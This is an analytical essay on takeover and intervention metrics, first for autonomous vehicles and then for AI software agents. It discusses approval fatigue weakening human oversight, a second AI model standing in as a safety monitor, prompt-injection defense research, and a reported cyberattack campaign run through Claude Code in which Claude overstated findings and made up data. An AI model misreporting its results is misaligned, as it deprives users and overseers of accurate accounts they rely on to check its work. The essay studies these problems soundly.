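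Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, attributes the figure of one accident per 178 disengagements, also given in Song and colleagues' review, to *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018). The figure covers California's reports up to January 2017. Banerjee and colleagues found 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements over almost the same period, or one accident per 127 disengagements. The 2017 paper's 26 collisions and 5,326 disengagements give one per 205.

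The last two papers report nearly identical disengagement totals, so the difference comes from the accident counts, mostly Cruise's. Banerjee and colleagues count 14 Cruise accidents, while the 2017 paper lists two, although its accident data should cover about four more months. This may be because Banerjee and colleagues included accidents from later in 2017, after their disengagement data ended.

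A ratio of one accident per 178 disengagements counts all accidents, most of which didn't follow a disengagement, so it doesn't show that one disengagement in 178 leads to a crash. In the 2017 paper, only six of the 26 collisions came after a takeover, or one for every 888 disengagements.

If takeovers predicted crashes well, the number of takeovers per crash should be similar across companies. The table uses the totals in Banerjee and colleagues' paper for the four companies with figures for both takeovers and crashes.

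| Company | Disengagements | Accidents | Disengagements per accident | Miles per disengagement | Miles per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 464 | 25 | 19 | 2,285 | 42,408 |
| Cruise | 284 | 14 | 20 | 35 | 715 |
| Nissan | 135 | 1 | 135 | 41 | 5,584 |
| Delphi | 572 | 1 | 572 | 35 | 19,751 |

Delphi had about 30 times as many disengagements per accident as Waymo. Some of that is luck, since Delphi had only one accident. But even if its expected number of accidents were 5.6, the highest average consistent with seeing one, Delphi would still have had about 100 disengagements per accident. The gap is more likely due to Waymo leaving its routine takeovers out of its reports and Delphi reporting more of them.

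Waymo had the lowest rates of both takeovers (disengagements) and accidents per mile. The other three companies had almost equal takeover rates, but their accident rates differed by a factor of up to 28. Counting only the two Cruise accidents in the 2017 paper would give Cruise about 5,000 miles per accident, and chance could then explain the remaining differences among the three. Four companies, two of them with one accident each, are too few to show how closely takeover and accident rates are related.

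### When the takeover is the danger

Some takeovers cause harm directly. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 40 people in a driving simulator whose automated mode shut off and left them in control. The car drifted out of its lane in 69 percent of cases, though all but one participant described their takeover as successful. The average maximum drift was 3 feet at 55 miles per hour and 6.5 feet at 65. Most participants first steered and accelerated instead of braking, and about a third of those who did this later remembered braking.

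Trained safety drivers would probably do better, but a shutdown may leave even them too little time to react. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test vehicle in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), small rounding errors caused a diagnostic program to raise a false alarm that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system shut off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Eliminating a false alarm like this reduces both disengagements and crashes, even if the software drives no better the rest of the time.

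### A 2025 study of the trend

*Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) gives a qualified yes to the question in its title. It covers 100,018 disengagements over 15.2 million km of automated driving by 12 companies from 2015 to 2022. The average distance between disengagements grew by about 1,100 km a year. The researchers conclude that the systems were maturing and that inconsistent reporting can't fully explain the increase.

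Apple reported 83,423 of the disengagements, or 83 percent, with only about a tenth of the vehicles. The 12 companies together had nearly 72,000 disengagements in one year, far more than in any other. Any trend in the pooled data therefore depends heavily on how Apple tested and what it chose to report.

The figures for Waymo alone avoid that problem but are erratic. Its systems initiated 107 disengagements for every 100 initiated by its safety drivers in 2021, but only four for every 100 in 2022. Such a large change in one year seems more likely to come from new test procedures or a new way of classifying events than from the software's driving ability, and the researchers mention changed protocols as a possibility. They also report an "ideal" fit between a sixth-degree curve and Waymo's perception-related disengagements. But the data on causes cover seven years, and such a curve can pass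 exactly through any seven points, so the fit is not evidence of a pattern.

The study acknowledges that the reports lack standard information on operating conditions, that companies use different thresholds for reporting, and that near misses without a takeover don't appear. More importantly for harm, it doesn't compare the trend with crashes. It cites a crash-severity model by Sinha and colleagues, who had cautioned that a fall in automatic disengagements doesn't necessarily mean better safety.

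### Cruise's good record

Cruise had one of the better disengagement records in California when it lost its permission to run cars without a driver. For 2020 it reported one disengagement every 28,520 miles. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* leaves Cruise out, but it reports about 0.04 disengagements per 1,000 km for Waymo in 2022, or about one every 15,500 miles. The comparison is rough because the years differ, but ranking the two companies by takeovers would have given no reason to expect Cruise to be the one that lost its permits.

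In August 2023, days after Cruise won approval to expand its commercial service, its cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The California State Assembly paper explains that the DMV could formally penalize Cruise only by suspending or revoking its permit, so the department instead got the company to agree to halve its fleet. After the October 2 crash, the department withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars, following claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the part that showed its car dragging a pedestrian.

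The Cruise case shows that a low takeover rate doesn't guarantee that a company is ready to run driverless cars. It can't show that the rate is useless, because some company with a good rate would eventually have a serious crash even if the rate predicted crashes very well on average. It also doesn't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous per mile than Waymo's. A human driver had thrown the pedestrian into the car's path, and the permit decision was partly about what Cruise had shown regulators.

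Supervised testing can also easily hide failures like Cruise's. When a car freezes at an intersection with a safety driver aboard, the driver takes over after a few seconds and drives on. A safety driver who had just felt the car hit someone would be very unlikely to let it pull over with the person underneath. Each of these takeovers would be one entry in a log, with the same weight as a takeover for a clumsy lane change. Without a driver, the frozen car can block a fire engine, and the car that pulls over can kill the person underneath.

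### How Waymo simulated the crashes that didn't happen

In Waymo's 2020 paper, Schwall and colleagues try to recover this missing information with a four-step procedure for working out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

1. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with what its sensors recorded. The simulator then runs the driving software for a few seconds to predict where the car would have gone.
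2. The simulator compares this path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If they never overlap, there is no contact.
3. If they do overlap, the recorded path may be unrealistic, because the other person was reacting to what the safety driver did. The simulator replaces it with a model of someone trying to avoid a collision, who notices the danger after a delay and then brakes or swerves within human limits.
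4. If there is still contact, the engineers estimate how severe it would have been from what the car hit, at what speed and at what angle.

The third step matters in the paper's crosswalk example. The operator took over to stop the car from slowing for a pedestrian, so the driver behind had no need to slow down. In the simulation, Waymo's car does slow. The car behind would hit it if that driver's recorded motion were repeated, so the model simulates how the driver would react.

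The engineers used the software version that was on the car at the time. A newer version would have given better but misleading results, because Waymo had already used the same takeovers to improve it.

The paper counts 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Waymo's cars actually touched something 20 times, but the paper replaces two of those contacts with simulated versions because the operator had taken over first and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse collision without the takeover.

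| Estimated severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Some chance of injury, with an airbag deploying in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 17 contacts with some chance of injury are simulated. A count of actual collisions would have left out nearly all of those 13 or included them in a milder form. This is good evidence that safety drivers were preventing harm, and that a company can't tell from its test crashes alone whether it is ready to remove them.

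The results depend on how Waymo models other road users. In one case, a car drove the wrong way toward the Waymo late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped in its lane and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. The engineers assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. That assumption is plausible, but if the simulated driver had swerved, there might have been no collision.

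Waymo's models also give a single response to each situation, while real people's responses vary. Suppose there are 100 takeovers after which a typical driver nearby would have braked in time, but one driver in ten would have been too slow. A model that gives every driver the typical response predicts no contacts, when the expected number is ten. The model can also predict too many contacts, if the typical driver would have crashed but some quicker drivers would not. The researchers chose single responses for simplicity and call the simulations "informative, but not definitive."

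The models are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the cases with different assumptions. The paper also includes too little driverless driving to check the predictions. Waymo's cars had driven 65,000 miles without an operator and had one collision, in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. The paper's combined rate for supervised driving implies about half a contact over that distance, so one collision neither confirms nor contradicts the simulations.

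### The best case for takeover data

The main advantage of counting takeovers is that they happen often. Suppose a company with Waymo's 2019 record changes its software and tests it for 200,000 miles. It can expect about 0.6 actual contacts, so it will probably see none or one whether the change helped or hurt. But it can expect around 950 takeovers, enough to detect a change of roughly 10 percent if the drivers and roads stay the same.

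Takeovers also happen before anyone has been hurt, and a recording shows what went wrong. Schwall and colleagues explain that when a simulation reveals a weakness, Waymo's engineers use the simulation to develop and test a fix. The engineers also add the event to a library of situations for testing future software. A takeover near a cyclist whose movements the software predicted badly can therefore lead to a fix that prevents a later crash, even if nobody counts the takeover toward a rate.

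Outsiders can also learn from the causes of disengagements. Ward used software to sort the 6,584 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2023 by cause. In 1,926 of them, or 29 percent, the car had wrongly predicted what would happen next and so planned a poor path. This shows engineers and regulators a specific weakness that they couldn't identify from a crash total.

But the public descriptions were too repetitive to be much use for individual cases. The 6,584 entries contained only 312 distinct descriptions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) similarly found distinct descriptions in only 4 percent of the reports for 2022 and 2023 combined. It also found that people initiated an average of 86 percent of the disengagements, some of them as a precaution. The companies kept the recordings that would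 show which of those disengagements mattered.

Takeover data is therefore most useful inside a company, where engineers can replay each event and nobody needs to compare the total with a competitor's. It is much less useful as a published annual rate.

### California's replacement measures

California abolished the annual disengagement reports when it approved new regulations on April 28, 2026. In explaining the decision, the California DMV wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights."

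That explanation doesn't name the stakeholders who asked for the main replacement, but the testing companies are obvious candidates because they had to do the reporting and several had publicly criticized the old metric. The department had issued a first draft of the regulations in August 2024, held a public workshop and a hearing, and revised the text twice after public comments.

The table shows what companies must now report, according to California State Assembly.

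| Measure | What the company reports | Testing permit | Deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction | Yes | Yes |
| Immobilization | Each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Each sharp slowdown in automated mode on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour | Yes | No |
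| Distance | Total miles driven | Yes | Yes |
| Crashes | Each crash, in the format the federal government uses | Yes | Yes |

Extending the reports to deployed cars is a large improvement, because the old disengagement rule covered only testing. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, while all companies together logged a little over 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year. But the system-failure measure will probably add little for deployed robotaxis, since it requires a test driver to take over and these cars don't carry one.

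Immobilization reports capture harm that takeover counts missed. A robotaxi that blocks a street can delay an ambulance without touching anyone. Companies must report how long the car was stopped before a person drove it away, what they tried first, whether the car blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars got stuck at once.

An immobilization counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, so the definition can miss long stops. During a power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. Many of these stops might not have counted as immobilizations because the cars eventually finished their trips. A regulator who wanted to measure obstruction would do better to count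 every stop longer than, say, two minutes, however it ended.

A hard-braking event is a deceleration of more than 5 meters per second squared that lasts at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 meters per second. A car that slowed from 40 to 33 miles per hour in just over half a second would qualify. Hard braking is plausibly connected with crashes, because a car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal investigators examined unnecessary braking by Cruise vehicles after several such collisions and closed the case in 2024, following a software recall.

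Even so, hard braking is ambiguous in much the same way as a takeover, because a car that stops sharply for a child has done what it should. Companies have to report what kind of object triggered the braking, which may help to separate good stops from bad ones. The 35-mile-per-hour limit is harder to justify if the aim is to prevent minor collisions. Dixit and colleagues found that all the early California accidents happened at low speeds near intersections on urban streets, some of which may have had lower speed limits.

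Improving the old reports may also have been better than dropping them. A year before the repeal, *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* called for a standard format that included each car's operating conditions, software updates, traffic complexity and near misses. Such reports would have cost companies more to prepare, and safety drivers would still have differed in when they stepped in. But the reports would have continued a record that began in 2014. The new failure counts can't simply extend that record because they cover different events.

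According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions of the new regulations applied at once and others would follow over the coming months. The first full year of the new figures will therefore be the earliest useful test of whether they are better than the old ones.

### Crash rates as the alternative

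A crash rate measures harm much more directly than a takeover rate, and it doesn't rise when a safety driver is cautious. It is clearly the better measure for a large driverless fleet. The strongest example is Waymo, which through June 2026 had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over the same distance.

The choice of human benchmark can change this comparison a lot, though, as the early California studies show. Google's cars had one crash every 47,148 miles in the first reports. Dixit and colleagues compared this with one crash every 2.07 million miles for California drivers, which makes Google's cars look 44 times worse. The benchmark in the 2017 paper by Favarò and colleagues, one crash every 500,000 miles, would make them look 11 times worse.

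Neither figure was a fair comparison. Dixit and colleagues point out that their data on human drivers covered only state, US and interstate roads, while the companies had to report crashes on every type of road. The companies also reported collisions so minor that ordinary drivers would soon have forgotten them. In two of the 26 accidents in the 2017 paper, neither vehicle was damaged.

Counting only injury crashes reduces this problem, because people are more likely to report them. But some human drivers still don't report minor injuries, so an analyst has to estimate how many go unreported. The analyst also has to match the human benchmark to the places where the robotaxis drive.

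Companies can also change a crash count by deciding which collisions to include. Tesla's "notable incidents," for example, seem to exclude collisions in which someone hit a stationary robotaxi. At least nine of the 18 actual contacts in Schwall and colleagues' paper were of this kind. In eight, another vehicle rear-ended a stopped Waymo, and in one, a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into the side of a stopped car. Applying Tesla's apparent exclusion to Waymo would therefore have cut its count of actual contacts at least in half.

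The exclusion is less misleading for serious harm, because none of those nine contacts was likely to injure anyone, and all four actual contacts with some chance of injury would have stayed in the count. A company that wanted to leave out trivial collisions could say so and set a severity threshold, which would keep a serious crash in the count whether or not the company's car was moving.

Federal crash reports are easier to compare across companies because every company uses the same broad definition. The California State Assembly counts 927 crashes in a recent 12-month period. Since the reports began in 2021, there had been 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals aren't adjusted for miles driven, so they tend to grow as companies drive more. Because California now requires every permit holder to report both crashes and miles, outsiders should be able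 to calculate each company's crash rate, at least in that state. They still won't know how many of those miles each company drove on highways or in dense cities, and they won't have human crash data that follow the same reporting rule.

Crash rates also take a long time to measure. A new company with 50 cars may go years before it has enough injury crashes to draw any conclusions, and a regulator has to decide during that time whether to let it remove its drivers. Takeovers are a tempting measure at that stage because no other data is as plentiful.

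A large company could test directly whether takeover rates predict injury crashes. For each software release, it would compare the rate of necessary takeovers in supervised tests with the injury-crash rate when the same release later drove the same roads without a human driver. If each release covered 20 million driverless miles at Waymo's current rate, it would have about 14 injury crashes, with an interval of roughly 8 to 23. One release would therefore prove little, and data from ten or more might reveal a strong connection but would not reveal a weak one.

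## Takeover metrics for software agents

A safety driver helps a car by taking the controls, usually within a second or two. People help software agents in several ways, sometimes days after the agent has finished. A user may approve an action before the agent takes it, interrupt the agent while it works, answer its questions, correct its result afterward, or discard the result and redo the work.

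Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent requests permission to run 20 commands, and the programmer approves 19 and rejects one. The agent asks what the program should do in an unusual case. Later the programmer interrupts the agent because it has started editing the wrong file. The next day a colleague finds that the fix broke something else and spends an hour rewriting the fix.

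| What someone counts | Count for this task | What else affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 20 | The user's permission settings |
| Rejected requests | 1 | Whether the user reads the requests |
| Questions from the agent | 1 | How readily its developers trained it to ask |
| Interruptions | 1 | Whether the user is watching |
| Corrected or redone work | 1 | Whether anyone checks the result |

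The agent therefore needed help once, 20 times or 23 times, depending on the definition. Changing how people supervise it can also change which row the help is counted in. If the programmer lets the agent run commands without asking, the first two counts fall to zero. The command the programmer would have rejected now runs and may lead to an interruption, a correction the next day, or an error that nobody finds.

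The help that took the most time in this example was the colleague's hour of rewriting, and a figure published on the day the agent finished would have left it out. Late correction is often acceptable in software because a programmer can restore an earlier version of the code, whereas a car collision can't be undone. But because mistakes may be corrected later, a run without interruptions is weaker evidence of good work than an uneventful drive is of good driving.

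### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions across its coding agent, Claude Code, and agents that customers had built on its Claude models.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The two results together are better evidence that the agent improved than a falling takeover rate alone, because success rate measures the quality of its work.

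It still has weaknesses. Claude judged both how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded. The success figure covers only the hardest of four categories, while the intervention figure seems to cover every session, so staff may not have intervened any less on the hardest tasks. Sessions can also contain different amounts of work. If people had started splitting their work into shorter sessions, interventions per session would have fallen even if they were helping just as often per hour.

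Among Claude Code users generally, those with more experience used full auto-approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often. Full auto-approval lets the agent act without asking permission. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, compared with about 9 percent for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

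Anthropic's explanation for the second figure is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is more plausible than the agent getting worse as its users gain experience, which the figure would suggest if read as a takeover rate. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. It also acknowledges that they may give the agent harder tasks, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

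The trend could also reflect which users keep using the agent. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have quit long before reaching 750 sessions. Following the same people over time would show how much individuals change.

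Users may interrupt an agent even when it hasn't made a mistake. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19 percent, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

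Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the largest group of stops, 35 percent, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Another 12 percent were requests for passwords or other access, which even a perfect agent would need. Anthropic regards the questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessarily or at the wrong moments. A developer could reduce the number of questions by training the agent to guess, but users might then interrupt it more often or fail to notice its errors.

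Anthropic's study measures how long the agent works before stopping. This is like the time between takeovers, except that a turn also ends when the agent succeeds, so an agent that finishes the same job in half the time scores worse. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The headline figure is the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It shows what the most ambitious users were doing, but almost nothing about ordinary use.

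### Counting tool calls

Anthropic couldn't link separate requests from customer-built agents into sessions, so it sampled tool calls instead. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Of nearly one million sampled calls, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

The 73 percent is a share of tool calls, not of tasks. Each sampled call is 30 times as likely to come from a given task with 300 calls as from one with ten. If people supervise 90 tasks of ten calls each, and agents do ten tasks of 300 calls each with nobody involved, then people are involved in 90 percent of the tasks but in only 900 of the 3,900 calls, or 23 percent.

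In Anthropic's data, the share of tasks with a person involved was probably higher than the share of calls. Anthropic found human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, and the complex tasks were likely longer. But Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic checked the results, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

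A sample of tool calls is appropriate for some purposes, such as estimating how many irreversible actions agents take. To estimate how often a user can hand over a job and leave the agent unattended, the sample should consist of whole jobs.

### How users' choices change the trend

Users choose which tasks to give a software agent, and a shift toward easier tasks can improve its figures, just as more highway miles can improve a car's. Suppose an agent needs one intervention in an easy session and six in a hard one. If 20 percent of sessions are easy, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5 interventions per session. If 60 percent are easy, the average falls to 3, almost as large a drop as the one among Anthropic's staff.

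Users may well move in this direction as they learn. A programmer who has watched an agent fail at a certain kind of task will stop assigning it, and interventions will then fall because the programmer has become better at delegating. Growing trust could instead lead users to try harder tasks, as it can with car owners. The doubled success rate on the hardest tasks suggests that Anthropic's staff were not simply switching to easy work, but it doesn't rule out a change in the mix of tasks.

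The longest turns in Anthropic's data became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and the company suggested possible reasons unrelated to the model. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. A company could remove such effects by giving each new version of an agent the same tasks and its human supervisors the same instructions.

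### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which the company calls approval fatigue. Safety drivers also lose vigilance, but unlike an inattentive driver, who does nothing, an inattentive user keeps clicking "approve" and leaves a record that looks like careful supervision.

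The 93 percent approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive, because a user who read every request would approve the same share if 93 percent were harmless. To measure attentiveness, a company would need to know which requests were bad and how many of those users approved. It could have experts review a sample of approved actions, or insert a few harmless test requests that any attentive person would reject. The result would be an estimate of d, the share of hazards that the person catches in the earlier model of safety drivers.

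Approval counts are nearly useless as a measure of human control because tired users can approve requests without reading them. A user who does this 100 times has, by one definition, intervened 100 times despite contributing nothing. Counts of rejections and takeovers also fall when users stop paying attention.

Anthropic also built a mode in which a second AI model, instead of the user, decides whether to allow an action. Turning it on removes most permission requests, so the agent appears to need much less help. Whether the work is safer depends on whether the second model catches bad actions better than a tired person does.

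Anthropic uses its findings on experienced users to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action, which it expects to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Approval fatigue supports that argument, though Anthropic sells the product and would benefit from fewer restrictions. The case for replacing approval with interruption is less complete, because the study shows that experienced users interrupt more often but does not show how many dangerous actions they miss.

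### Measures for agents under test

Researchers can control the tasks in a benchmark, and several groups have proposed ways to count help there. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, survey the field and list two simple measures:

intervention rate = tasks with an intervention ÷ all tasks

interventions per step = all interventions ÷ all steps

Two further measures come from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their "HITL load" (for "human in the loop") is the total number of interventions on the tasks that the agent completed. The other is the task completion rate within k interventions:

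TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k interventions ÷ all tasks

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes alone. If k has no limit, TCR@k is an ordinary completion rate, with as much help allowed as needed.

| Task | Steps | Interventions | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 10 | 0 | Yes, with an error that nobody noticed |
| C | 20 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 60 | 4 | Yes |
| E | 100 | 15 | No |

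Three of the five tasks had an intervention, so the intervention rate is 60 percent. There were 20 interventions in 200 steps, or 0.1 per step. The HITL load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. TCR@0 is 40 percent, TCR@1 is 60 percent, and TCR@4 is 80 percent.

The HITL load leaves out task E, which accounts for 15 of the 20 interventions. Kolluri and colleagues have a good reason to exclude it, since in most of their failed runs the agent kept attempting actions that the security rules blocked, and a real user would soon have given up. But the exclusion means a better agent can have a worse load. If an improved version completed task E with the same 15 interventions, the load would rise from 5 to 20. TCR@k doesn't have this problem, because completing another task can only raise it.

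The researchers were studying protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in an email or web page that it will read. Their software checks each action against a security policy and counts an intervention for each action it can't show to be compliant. A looser policy would lower the HITL load even if the agent did exactly the same things. No people took part in these tests, and the researchers assume that a person would approve each flagged action, so the measure doesn't show whether real people would notice an attack.

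Interventions also vary in how much human effort they take. In the researchers' example, an agent must carry out ten tasks listed in an email. It can ask the user to approve each action, which takes ten interventions, or ask once whether the email is trustworthy. Asking once cuts the count by 90 percent, but a careless answer then lets through ten actions instead of one. Their agent, which can choose between these methods, needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions on one benchmark than the previous system. Some of that reduction presumably came from asking broader questions.

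TCR@k is still a clear improvement on a single completion rate. The paper points out that earlier research compared secured agents that were allowed no help with unsecured agents that effectively had unlimited approval. The secured agents looked less capable partly for this reason. Plotting TCR@k for every k shows how much help each agent had.

### The least help needed

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the fact that developers choose how often an agent consults its user. The same model with the same tools can ask before every step or never ask at all. They therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", which looks for the lowest level of help at which the agent reaches a set accuracy:

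least help = lowest level of involvement at which accuracy ≥ T

T is the required accuracy, and the levels are the roles a user can have. An observer can only watch or switch the agent off. An approver signs off on actions and removes obstacles, a consultant gives advice and preferences, a collaborator shares the work, and an operator directs the work. The tester first runs the agent with an observer, then gives the user a more active role in each round until the agent reaches T.

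Suppose an agent completes 55 percent of tasks with an observer, 70 percent with an approver and 84 percent with a consultant. If the accuracy threshold T is 80 percent, the agent needs a consultant. If T is 85 percent, it needs at least a collaborator. One percentage point of accuracy can change the result by one level, so a tester should publish the accuracy at every level, not just the final label.

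The label also doesn't record how much help the agent needed within a level. A consultant, for example, may have answered one question or fifty. The result also depends on the user's skill, since an expert programmer's advice could get an agent past the threshold when a beginner's would not. An agent that reaches 84 percent still fails on 16 percent of tasks, and the procedure doesn't measure whether the user could tell which tasks those were.

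### Rescue rate

A benchmark can also measure what the help achieves. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, ran agents on 397 tasks, first alone and then with a person as an equal partner, and calculated

rescue rate = tasks that fail alone but succeed with help ÷ tasks that fail alone

Another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, played the human. The highest rescue rate was 65.4 percent, for an agent also running on GPT-4.1 in a set of 30 research tasks. That agent's success rate rose from 13.3 to 66.7 percent.

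The rescue rate leaves out tasks that the agent completes alone but fails with help. These percentages show that there was one such task. The agent completed four of the 30 tasks alone, and help rescued 17 of the 26 it had failed. If it had still completed its original four, its total with help would have been 21, but it was 20.

On the 31 airline tasks, the same agent lost more successes with help than it gained. It completed five tasks alone. With help, it completed two of the 26 it had failed, a rescue rate of 7.7 percent, but it failed four of the five it had completed alone, so its total fell to three. Someone who saw only the rescue rate would conclude that the help had been slightly useful.

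Luck could account for some of the changes in both directions, since an agent may fail at a task once and succeed the next time. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per setting. A second unaided run would have shown how many tasks the agent "rescued" just by trying again. They do report the numbers of rescued and broken tasks for a different comparison, in which making the simulated person more active rescued 27 tasks and broke 13.

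The researchers also found that more human involvement was not associated with larger gains. A simulated person took 41 percent of the steps in one weak model's coding tasks, but the model's performance did not improve. The researchers call this share of steps the "human intervention rate". Lassiter and Bent use the same name for the share of tasks with an intervention, so two papers could report human intervention rates of 41 and 60 percent for the same runs.

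### What undetected errors do to these measures

Task B in the example had an error that nobody noticed. The table shows how the measures would change if someone found the error and counted the task as a failure. The rescue rate is based on the assumption that the agent would have failed tasks C, D and E without help.

| Measure | Before the error is found | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 60% | 60% |
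| Interventions per step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| HITL load | 5 | 5 |
| TCR@0 | 40% | 20% |
| TCR@4 | 80% | 60% |
| Rescue rate | 67% | 50% |

The first three measures don't change, because they count help and nobody helped with task B. The others change only because someone checked the result. Benchmarks include this check by design, and these measures are only as reliable as the checker. In ordinary use there may be no checker, and an agent whose mistakes the user can't see will score better than one whose mistakes are visible.

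### The 80 to 90 percent claim

Many people encounter these measures as a single percentage. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It said AI had performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign, with a person needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each attack.

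Critics asked what the percentage referred to. The announcement applied it to the campaign, while Anthropic's longer report applied it to "tactical operations", which would exclude planning and the choice of targets. A campaign also has no natural unit, so the AI share depends on what is counted. Suppose an agent carries out 990 actions in eight hours, and people spend two hours carrying out ten actions and making all five decisions about whether to continue. The AI share is then 99 percent of the actions, 80 percent of the hours and none of the decisions.

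Anthropic also sees only part of the human work. Its records include what users typed and what Claude did, but not the time people spent elsewhere preparing for the attack, studying the results or using other tools. Leaving out that time would make the automated share too high. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers needed to check its results, and they may have done some of that checking where Anthropic couldn't see it.

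The four to six decision points are easier to interpret than the percentage because they are counted per attack. They show that people couldn't simply start the agent and leave. The percentage supports the more limited conclusion that the agent did a large amount of work with little direction. That matters for security even if the true share was 60 percent, because a few people could attack more targets at once.

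### Whole projects and parts of projects

The Remote Labor Index counts only whole projects, which avoids the problem of dividing them up. An AI agent works on a freelance project without human help, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports the best published rate, 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out less than a year earlier. On the index's 240 projects, these rates correspond to 38 successes and six. The 95 percent interval for 38 successes is about 12 to 21 percent, so the agents clearly improved. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for the same model,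 based on 218 of the projects.

The projects are real assignments from 358 freelancers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes them as self-contained and spread over 23 fields, including software, design, architecture, data analysis and video animation. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, says it chose freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished product. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200.

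This selection makes the results easier to judge, but it leaves out work that depends on knowing the company, attending meetings or finding out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such benchmarks would not mean that AI could do a whole digital profession from start to finish. A low score also doesn't show that AI is of little use in a profession, because the index includes a lot of visual and audio work, and an agent that is excellent at data analysis can still have a low overall rate.

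Each project also counts equally, whatever its size. The 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, an average of over 25 each, so a few large projects must raise the average far above the median. The share of hours automated could therefore differ from 15.8 percent, but it is probably not much lower, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer.

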